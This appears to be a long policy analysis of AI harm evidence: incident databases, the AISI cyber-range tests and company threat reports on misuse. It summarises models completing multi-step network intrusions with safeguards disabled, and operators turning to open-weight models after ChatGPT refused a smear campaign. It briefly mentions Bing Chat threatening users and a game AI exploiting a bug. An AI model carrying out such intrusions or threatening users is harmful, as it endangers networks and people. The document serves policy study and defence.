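Hoffmann also writes that, so far, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". If so, a law that selects models by training compute would miss most of the harm.

She supports this with a series of examples and doesn't calculate a correlation. Two of the examples involve systems that are nothing like frontier models. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The other system, ShotSpotter, listens for gunfire. After Chicago's police adopted it, the extra call-outs slowed their response to 911 calls.

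Establishing a correlation would require measures of capability and harm for each system, preferably adjusted for how many systems there are or how much people use them. Suppose 1,000 simple systems caused 100 incidents and ten advanced models caused ten. The simple systems would have caused ten times as many incidents in total, but the advanced models would have caused ten times as many per system. The AIID cannot show which kind of system causes more incidents on average, since it does not count the systems that caused no trouble and often does not identify the model. Simple systems have also had longer to accumulate incidents. Hoffmann herself notes that general-purpose models account for more of the AIID's misuse cases than specialised systems do.

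The examples do show, more narrowly, that a weak system can do serious damage when a court or a welfare agency relies on it. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would miss both COMPAS and the Arkansas algorithm. That is a serious fault if the law is meant to prevent harms like these, but not if it is meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

### Large companies and missing names

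Richards and colleagues downloaded all 962 incidents in the AIID on 10 March 2025, along with 4,743 news reports, and sorted the incidents by developer and deployer. The two were the same in almost 45% of incidents. The AIID listed both as different parties in about 27%, and identified neither in 9.4% (roughly 90 incidents). Large technology companies were the developer or deployer in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where one party was both.

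The 35% figure mostly concerns products other than frontier models, so it gives little support to laws about the largest developers. The researchers compiled their list of companies partly from web searches, and it includes Tesla, TikTok and Twitter as well as Google and OpenAI. In 174 incidents, a company on the list was both developer and deployer, and its users came to harm. Richards and colleagues divide these broadly into social media cases, such as TikTok's feed showing new users false claims about the war in Ukraine, and incidents involving Tesla, including 41 crashes. A frontier law may well cover a company such as Google, but the law's duties apply to frontier models and have little to do with how the company ranks videos. None of these studies counts how many incidents involved a model above 10^26 FLOP.

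In 37% of incidents where the developer and deployer were different organisations, a public institution had deployed the system and members of the public were harmed. About a third of these cases involved the police. These figures may partly reflect the interests of the people submitting reports, since a small team of AIID editors submitted many of the police cases.

About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, most of them shared anonymously on social media. In one case, at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, a 14-year-old said she was one of more than 30 girls whose photographs someone had turned into fake nudes. The police did not recover any of the images. Richards and colleagues found that cases like this drew unusually strong public reactions, and New Jersey committed to drafting new laws after the Westfield incident. They add that the debate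 focused on punishing the perpetrators and largely ignored the platforms that helped hide them.

Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the kinds of AI harm they later become involved in, so they looked for incidents involving companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved one, leaving 6,771 (75%) that did not.

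The 6,771 incidents include some at privately held companies, so they don't show that obscure actors cause three-quarters of AI harm. OpenAI alone has more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next most among private companies. Whether a company files with the SEC depends on how it raises money, and is a poor guide to its size or how advanced its models are.

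Malicious actors and misuse account for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43%. In 1,706 of those, the records name no organisation that provided or deployed the AI system. When Allmendinger and colleagues narrowed the set to the 1,901 incidents they could compare with a company's filings from before and after the event, the share of malicious incidents fell from 43% to 8%, while the share involving AI failures and limitations rose from 13% to 30%. Malfunctions are therefore far more common than misuse in a sample of large listed companies, although the reverse is true across all recorded incidents.

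Even a named company may not have caused the harm. In most of the fraud cases linked to registered companies, a user or a third party had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The researchers labelled each harm in their dataset as arising from intended use or misuse and, for misuse, recorded whether a deployer, a user or an outsider was responsible. The paper does not report the totals for these labels, which would most directly show who causes recorded harm.

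### Why the counts of deliberate harm differ

Researchers at MIT run a tracker that classifies every incident in the AIID. As of November 2026, about half of the incidents were classified as intentional, whereas Hoffmann had found that most incidents in her sample from the same database were unintentional. The tracker's largest category was malicious actors, and the second largest was AI system safety, failures and limitations. Most of the malicious incidents were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos.

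The two results may be closer than they sound. "Most" could mean 55%, and a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points when the share is near half. If half of the AIID's incidents were intentional, such a sample could plausibly show 45%.

Hoffmann's coding rule also lowers her figure. She counts an ambiguous case as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent, because outsiders seldom know what a company intended. This affects cases where a company may have foreseen the harm and gone ahead anyway, which she would usually class as integration harm. A language model assigns the tracker's labels. MIT says the model's labels match expert consensus about as closely as two human experts' labels match each other, but warns that some will still be wrong.

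The largest category differs between schemes mainly because each scheme divides up the incidents differently. The following figures are invented, and the last column gives the most likely category in the MIT scheme.

| 100 invented incidents | Number | CSET mechanism | MIT category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users turn ordinary tools to harm | 25 | Misuse | Malicious actors |
| People build tools for harm | 17 | Harm by design | Malicious actors |
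| Systems malfunction | 18 | AI failure | AI system safety |
| Systems treat groups unfairly | 14 | AI failure | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Chatbots give false answers | 12 | AI failure | Misinformation |
| Working systems do damage in their setting | 14 | Integration harm | Several |

The largest category is AI failure in the CSET scheme (44 incidents, against 25 for misuse) and malicious actors in the MIT scheme (42, against 18 for AI system safety). Both schemes cover the same incidents, 42% of which are deliberate. The rankings differ because CSET splits deliberate harm into several categories and groups most errors together, while MIT does roughly the opposite. Allmendinger and colleagues use MIT's categories, so their 43% for malicious actors is only partly independent support for the tracker's ranking.

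Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their AI coders to classify a faked political video as malicious if a campaign, a state or a named group made or spread it. If a single fake spreads and nobody identifies a source, it counts as misinformation. The same video could therefore change category when a journalist discovers who made it.

The share of incidents involving malice also depends on the date of the sample. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in eight of the 92 incidents then in the AIID, or 9%. In two of those eight, the malice was attributed to software, including a video game program that exploited a bug to overpower human players. Since then, image and voice generators have become cheap and easy to use, and Hoffmann reports a surge in incidents involving fake pornography. Li and colleagues also found that malicious use was prevalent among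 the 499 generative AI incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC. Most of the 499 arose from how people used the systems, and most of the harm fell on people other than the user. They contrast this with an earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which the person harmed was usually the user.

The balance between accidental and intentional harm in the AIID has changed over time. A study that includes many older incidents will find more faulty algorithms, while a study of recent generative AI will find more fraud and fake images.

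### What the records leave out

All three databases depend on news coverage. Journalists prefer events that are surprising or connected to a current debate, and Hoffmann suspects that this makes misuse look more common relative to dull harms such as bad shift schedules. Slow damage hardly appears because the databases record events. If students gradually stopped learning to write because chatbots wrote for them, there would be no single event to record.

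The AIID also draws almost entirely on English-language media, so it probably misses scams reported mainly in Chinese or Vietnamese. The OECD monitor includes some stories in other languages, but Allmendinger and colleagues still warn that large companies from the English-speaking world appear too often in the merged data. A count of incidents by country would therefore partly reflect where English-speaking reporters work.

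Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm. One entry, ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, covered more than 18,000 people, while another may describe a single crash or insulting message. The Westfield case counts as one incident but had perhaps 30 victims. MIT tries to correct for this by scoring each incident's severity in ten categories of harm, which lets researchers separate deaths from embarrassments. But the scores rest on the same news reports, and Li and colleagues sometimes had to imagine how bad an outcome might have been. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down and nobody could say whether the advice was right, they coded it as a serious harm to the user.

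The records contain especially little about what happens inside AI companies. The MIT tracker classifies only 2% of incidents as occurring before deployment. Journalists can see a crashed car much more easily than a failed laboratory experiment, so this low figure doesn't necessarily mean that development is fairly safe. Companies rarely volunteer the information. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings, the company involved had reported only 33 in those filings. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* includes four incidents caused by a company's own employees, among them staff at a home security firm who watched customers' private videos. The true share of incidents caused by employees is probably larger.

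Finally, the databases contain only actors who were involved in an incident. Researchers can use them to estimate roughly how much recorded harm involved the actors a law covers, but not what proportion of those actors caused harm, because nobody keeps a matching list of businesses that used AI and hurt no one. A critic who says a law would burden thousands of harmless firms may be right, but could not prove it from these databases.

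### Which comparisons hold up

The safest claims are that a type of harm happens at all, because a few well-documented cases are enough to prove them. For example, simple systems and public agencies have both caused serious harm. The errors in the Arkansas algorithm were real, even though biased news coverage may distort how often such cases appear to occur.

Deliberate harm also seems to make up a large part of recent records. Hoffmann's 48 unresolved incidents were all deliberate, so intentional harm accounts for at least 24% of her sample even with her cautious rule. Allmendinger and colleagues put malicious actors and misuse at 43%, and in the MIT tracker, intentional harm makes up about half. It is less certain that deliberate harm is the most common kind, since that depends on the categories and on what journalists choose to cover. Companies' reports on accounts they have banned show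 deliberate misuse in more detail, but only on their own services.

The shortage of names in deepfake and fraud cases is probably also real. Richards and colleagues found it in the AIID's deployer and developer labels, and Allmendinger and colleagues found it in a much larger collection after discarding those labels and returning to the articles. Better news coverage might not reduce the shortage, because a victim who never realises that the voice on the phone was synthetic will not report an AI incident. In the 1,706 malicious incidents with no named provider or deployer, a law that puts duties on either of them could be applied only after someone identified them.

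The incident databases are a poor basis for comparing individual companies. Tesla has many recorded crashes, but the databases do not record how many miles its cars drove, and OpenAI's high count may reflect the number of people who use ChatGPT as much as how carefully the company runs it. The figures on EU law are more useful to lawmakers. The MIT tracker estimates that 5% of AIID incidents involve uses that the AI Act would prohibit and 26% involve uses that it would class as high-risk. Even if the classifier mislabeled a fair number of incidents, well over half would fall outside the Act's two strictest categories for AI uses.

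## Can past incidents show who will cause the worst harm?

A lawmaker guided only by incident counts would regulate deepfake fraud and faulty public algorithms before frontier developers. Supporters of frontier laws rightly point out that these counts measure how often harm happens, and lawmakers may reasonably care more about how severe it is. The counts also cannot include harm from abilities that models have only just acquired.

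### Many small losses and one large one

Suppose 1,000 people in a country each lose $10,000 a year to AI-assisted scams, for a total of $10 million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a frontier model to cause a $10 billion loss, perhaps by disabling the banking system. The expected loss from such an attack (its probability multiplied by the damage) is $100 million a year, ten times the loss from the scams.

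An incident database could make scams look more dangerous than frontier models even if the reverse is true. If frontier models have a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years pass without one. The database would then contain, say, 10,000 scams and nothing from frontier models.

The comparison depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is invented. At 0.1% the two dangers are equal, and at 0.01% the scams are ten times worse. A lawmaker choosing between them would need to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, and past incidents are almost useless for that.

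### What ten quiet years can rule out

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is p and each year is independent of the others, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10. At a yearly risk of 10%, that chance is 35%, so ten years without one would not be surprising. The chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), which is about 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 26%.

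A risk of zero fits a quiet decade even better than a risk of 26% does. But we can't tell from the data whether the risk is zero, 1% or 10%, and more years of data would narrow the range only slowly.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk that still fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 (about as long as ChatGPT has been public) | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

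The last row is the one that matters for the scam example, since 0.1% is the point where the two dangers are equal.

Even these figures assume that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes every few months. If the annual risk started at 0.05% and doubled every year, there would be a 57% chance of no incident in the first ten years, but the risk in the eleventh year would be 51%, about twice the limit from the simple calculation.

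The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say this good record was one reason people neglected safety warnings. Even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

### Tests in place of a track record

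Past incidents provide only one trial a year, but researchers can run their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and has models try to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one of these ranges, which required a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had deliberately left a way in, and it reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

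AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it, and did not plant a way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. Its only instruction is to get a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research department's Windows machines.

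The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

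Twelve successes in a row are more informative than ten quiet years. By the same kind of calculation, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. AISI also collected its evidence in four days, before the model's release and without harming anyone.

That result is specific to the test network, though. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services, nobody defending it, and one of the standard Windows protections turned off. A router mistake also let the models pose as machines that were already inside. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that the test therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or do real damage on a live network.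 AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because models might achieve more with better tools or a larger budget.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a different test, which used challenges built on real software and hardware. The model succeeded 39% of the time at the "hard" level and never at the "elite" level. A legislature that wanted to use a test to decide when a law applies would have to choose it carefully, because the same model could pass one test and fail another.

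### From what a model can do to who would attack

Zero Energy measures what a model can do for whoever controls it with the safeguards off, but not how many such people there are or what they want. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. An outsider who wanted the full ability would have to bypass the safeguards, get approved access, steal the weights or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. The test doesn't estimate how likely any of these is.

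The last route may not take long. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. But the institute warns that this trend doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Each run in the test cost $168 and needed one instruction, which suggests that such attacks don't require a large budget or a skilled team. Access to the model could be the main obstacle.

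Real attackers have mostly used simpler methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models, and the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Counting incidents from this period would point to open models and resellers, while Zero Energy points to OpenAI.

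Evidence from incidents can also arrive late. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive forecast an unprecedented rise in incidents, and Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. The agency reported its "marked rise" three weeks later. This doesn't prove the forecast right, because a marked rise may be much smaller than an unprecedented one. But in September, someone waiting for incidents would have had little evidence to act on.

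Past attacks may still help predict who the attackers will be. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, old cases can help identify people with a motive, and tests can help estimate how much damage they could do. Old cases are less useful for identifying people who had the motive but lacked the skill, since few of them would appear in the record.

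A worrying test result also doesn't settle which party should have to act. NCSC addressed its warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to all organisations, which are the potential victims. OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards, and a company could repair its network. Zero Energy is evidence that somebody should act, but it doesn't show which of them a law should compel.

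### The case for the victims we know about

The argument from severity can be used to justify laws that cover too many people. If a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion justifies a law, so does a 0.001% yearly chance of losing $10 trillion, because the expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases. No realistic number of years without such a disaster could refute the smaller probability. Someone who imagined a large enough disaster could use the same calculation to justify covering everyone who fine-tunes a model or owns a gaming graphics card.

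A scam that takes $10,000 may take most of a family's savings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes risks with established evidence of harm from risks where the evidence is unclear but growing. Scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy violations are in the first group. AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control were in the second when the report came out in June 2025, though the evidence on hacking is much stronger now. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill and writes it for the second group, it leaves people exposed to the harms in the first.

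Lawmakers should compare the losses that each law would prevent, which may be far smaller than the total losses calculated above. A law that halved the scams would save $5 million a year. A frontier law that cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.98% would save an expected $2 million a year, so it would be the worse choice if the two cost the same. To save as much as the scam law, it would have to cut the risk to 0.95%. Nobody could observe a change that small, whereas the police could count scams to check whether they had halved.

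This is a serious objection to relying on expected losses alone, because anyone can make up a $10 trillion disaster. It is weaker when someone has demonstrated the danger, as AISI did by building a network and watching a model break into it. Requiring a demonstrated ability and a plausible way for someone to use it would exclude many speculative harms without waiting until people have been harmed.

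### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers have debated a similar question under the name "evidence-based AI policy". In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy" (*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, 2024). They also said that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. They wanted laboratory tests that could give early warning of future dangers, along with monitoring of misuse after release.

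Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed a sudden rise in such calls at the time. Many came from people who doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks, and they implied that laws should not address those risks until we know more. Casper and colleagues show that people can use the same demand against laws on everyday harm. They quote Jacob Helberg, then a Stanford adviser, who dismissed AI discrimination as a problem that lacked "massive evidence". The incident databases contain plenty of examples of it, so the dispute is largely about how much evidence each side requires.

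Casper and colleagues object mainly that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on unprecedented ones. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to companies, and that the tobacco industry once made similar appeals for more evidence. The ties are a good reason to examine the statement closely, but they don't make it wrong.

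Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, including registration of frontier systems, outside risk assessments and incident reports. On this view a crude compute threshold is acceptable, since a developer covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork, as with SB 53.

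This seems right for a handful of rich developers. It is less convincing for the law in the first section's example, which covered 1,000 businesses, 970 of them blameless. Casper and colleagues also don't address a circular problem. A law that collects reports only from frontier developers will produce a lot of evidence about them and almost none about Haotian or an Arkansas welfare agency. If later lawmakers set their scope by the evidence available, they may cover the same companies again.

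The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group objected to "highly committal" laws, which doesn't rule out lighter ones, and also suggested a registry of capable models. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which counts simulations and theoretical prediction as evidence. In the report's example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. This comparison somewhat overstates how reliable AI forecasting is, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, while AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science, according to the report.

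Both sides also face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. The California report takes the idea from an international review of AI safety, which adds that if abilities leap suddenly, waiting could make it impossible to limit the harm. AISI's results look like such a leap. On its ranges, one model sometimes beat a weak network, and about seven months later another always beat a hardened one.

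### Which decisions the evidence can settle

Incident records are enough to justify a law against harms that are already common, and they can help lawmakers decide whom it should cover. But they don't justify leaving frontier developers out of a law like SB 53, which is about rare catastrophes. Capability tests can show that a particular model belongs under such a law. They are weak support for heavy duties on any one group of users, because they don't show how likely an attack is in a given year or who would carry it out.

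Lawmakers must still decide how heavy a developer's duties should be while the probability is unknown. Bommasani and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on which response should follow from which finding. For instance, a 2025 law could have required that once a model takes over a hardened network unaided, its developer must let outsiders check its safeguards before release. People who disagreed about whether this would ever happen could still have agreed on the rule. SB 53 does something similar only indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow safety plans they write themselves. OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra its top "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and under SB 53 the consequences of that rating depend largely on OpenAI's own plan.

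## Who deliberately misuses the leading companies' models?

Unlike a test such as Zero Energy, Anthropic and OpenAI can sometimes identify attackers by monitoring their customers' accounts. Both companies investigate suspected misuse and publish some of what they find. They call the culprits threat actors, a term for any person, group or state that sets out to cause harm.

### 832 banned accounts

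In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated checks and its own investigators. The researchers left out banned accounts with too little detail to analyse, so the 832 are not a random sample.

The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and product could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. Claude, Anthropic's own model, graded the users' technical skill.

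Most users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to work on malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines in a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, about ten points above the average for all accounts.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring method may also have contributed, because accounts get points for how much the model could help. If Claude improved during the year, the same person making the same request would have scored higher by the end. The figures are therefore better evidence that misuse became more dangerous than that more dangerous people began misusing the model.

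Skill made little difference to how many techniques people attempted. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This doesn't show that novices succeeded nearly as often. The number of techniques is also a poor guide to danger. A state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. That group stood out because it had Claude carry out long stretches of its attacks with little supervision.

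### Spies, gangs, contractors and activists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude by other developers. The table gives a selection.

| Who acted | Aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
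| Russian-speaking spies | Intelligence on Ukraine and makers of military drones | Targeted more than 20 organisations and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system |
| People linked to Chinese police and state security | Monitoring critics at home and abroad | Picked out 10 private citizens for what officials call "control" |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Extortion | Took data belonging to about 200 clients of one software company |
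| An app studio in China | Money from users of fake dating apps | More than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| A French advertising agency | Political influence for paying clients | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with few real readers |
| One French-speaking activist | Exposing members of a political movement | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
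| A group in northern Yemen | Guided rockets and missiles | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |

Cases are often hard to attribute to one kind of actor. A consultant in Bamako, who seems to have worked alone, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering some 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic also investigated someone who tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. It concluded, with low confidence, that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an official. According to the company, a sophisticated attack no longer implies that a state was responsible, because lone activists and criminals now run similar ones.

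It is unclear whether the five biological cases involved any threat actors. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One scientist was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, research that could help health officials spot a coming pandemic but could also help someone start one. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

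Nearly all the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found only one case, of copying, on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It credits stronger safeguards. That is plausible, but Mythos is not open to the general public, and people probably had less time to misuse Fable than the older models. A law covering only each company's most capable model would therefore have missed almost every case in the report. SB 53 is broader, but it is unclear whether the smaller Claude models pass its compute threshold.

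OpenAI has found a similar mix of people. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes two scam networks that very likely operated from Cambodia. One posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men, and some of its workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The other invented law firms that offered to recover fraud victims' money. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported on another operation, in the Cambodian city of Poipet, which ran romance, investment and fake-police scams.

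Foreign political operatives also repeatedly misuse these models. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian campaign to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operatives set up a research centre and hired local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that Iranian operatives placed almost 100 articles under fake names. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on a six-point impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level.

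### One operation, several models

As early as October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported that threat actors were increasingly using more than one company's models. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude to write its AI personas' messages, a small model from another company to suggest replies for the real people it paid to pose as matches, and an image model to produce profile pictures. According to Anthropic, no single exchange with Claude revealed the fraud, because each looked like ordinary role-play.

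Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they know. Anthropic passed its findings on the dating apps to the other AI companies involved. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was producing political posts in batches of 50 and making them look like spontaneous public opinion.

But losing access to one model may not stop an operation. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI found that the campaign's posts reached almost nobody and its most popular video had four views. It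 is hard to credit the refusal for this, since influence operations often fail to find an audience.

The finished surveillance platform in Mali runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban interrupted the consultant's design work but did not affect the system already in use.

### What the reports leave out

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models. The law firm thinks that capable attackers may choose open models or other providers, so the 832 accounts probably understate what the best attackers do. This fits the NCSC's finding that attackers in late 2026 were combining cheap open models with illegally resold access to other models.

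The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. The report describes nine influence operations and only one scam, whereas fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up most of the malicious incidents in MIT's tracker. The focus on novelty could explain the difference, since most scams are not new, so Anthropic's case counts are weak evidence that propaganda is a much bigger problem than fraud.

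Commercial interests may also affect which cases a company reports. A threat report advertises the company's safeguards, and some cases help the company in other ways. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts that probably originated in China and generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if the public associates that complaint with Chinese propaganda. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose these accounts, though its description of them may be accurate.

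Outside sources support some of the cases. The FBI has issued a public warning about the fake law firms, and Microsoft independently described the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to the Russian spies. The damage figures are less reliable. The claim that the fake dating agency took in thousands of dollars a day comes from the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI could not verify it. The reports are good evidence that states, criminal groups and individuals all misuse the leading models, but they don't reliably show how much of the misuse each accounts for.

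### Prosecuting or sanctioning the user

Most countries already have laws against hacking, fraud and extortion. These apply directly to the people in the reports but are hard to enforce against them. In 2023 the US Department of Justice charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad. More than two years later, the user who had asked about Takaichi was still writing progress reports on similar harassment.

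Sanctions have a similar weakness. Anthropic banned a procurement manager in Moscow who was using Claude to buy equipment for Russian customers, probably including the defence industry. In briefings, the manager openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The controls had evidently made buying harder, since the manager needed intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, but they did not stop the attempt.

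Sometimes the government that could prosecute the misuse is the customer. Anthropic says the Malian platform was designed to get around a national rule that requires a court order for certain records. Mali's intelligence service is unlikely to pursue the man who built it. In other cases there may be no crime. The Kenyan posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and writing them may have broken only the companies' own rules.

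### What developers must detect and report

The main reason to place duties on developers rather than users is that a developer can close an account in Yemen or Russia without anyone else's cooperation. But the effect may be brief. After Anthropic shut down a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, its operator returned within days. Still, a ban delays the user, and the developer's investigation may give governments information they would not otherwise have.

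Current laws require only part of this work.

| Step | What the law requires | What companies decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Detect misuse | SB 53: large frontier developers must write and follow a plan for catastrophic risk. EU AI Act: developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks | Whether to look for everyday fraud or small propaganda campaigns |
| Ban the user | Sanctions can forbid a company to serve particular people or countries | Most other bans, under the company's terms of use |
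| Report to the authorities | SB 53: "critical safety incidents". EU AI Act: "serious incidents" involving systemic-risk models | Most suspected crimes and threats |
| Tell the public and other companies | SB 53: the safety plan and basic facts about new models | Threat reports and tips about users |

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But very little of what the threat reports describe counts as a critical safety incident. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The ShinyHunters thefts would probably not count, because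 people directed them and no single theft is known to have cost $1 billion. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to someone's health or property, but it still covers only harm that has happened, so a company that discovers a plan in time may not have to report it.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, says OpenAI flagged an 18-year-old's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not tell the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people, most of them children, and then herself. The province alleges that safety staff had recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Kitson's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after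 Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (2026) says the case has started a debate about whether developers' responsibility to report threats outweighs their duty to keep users' conversations confidential.

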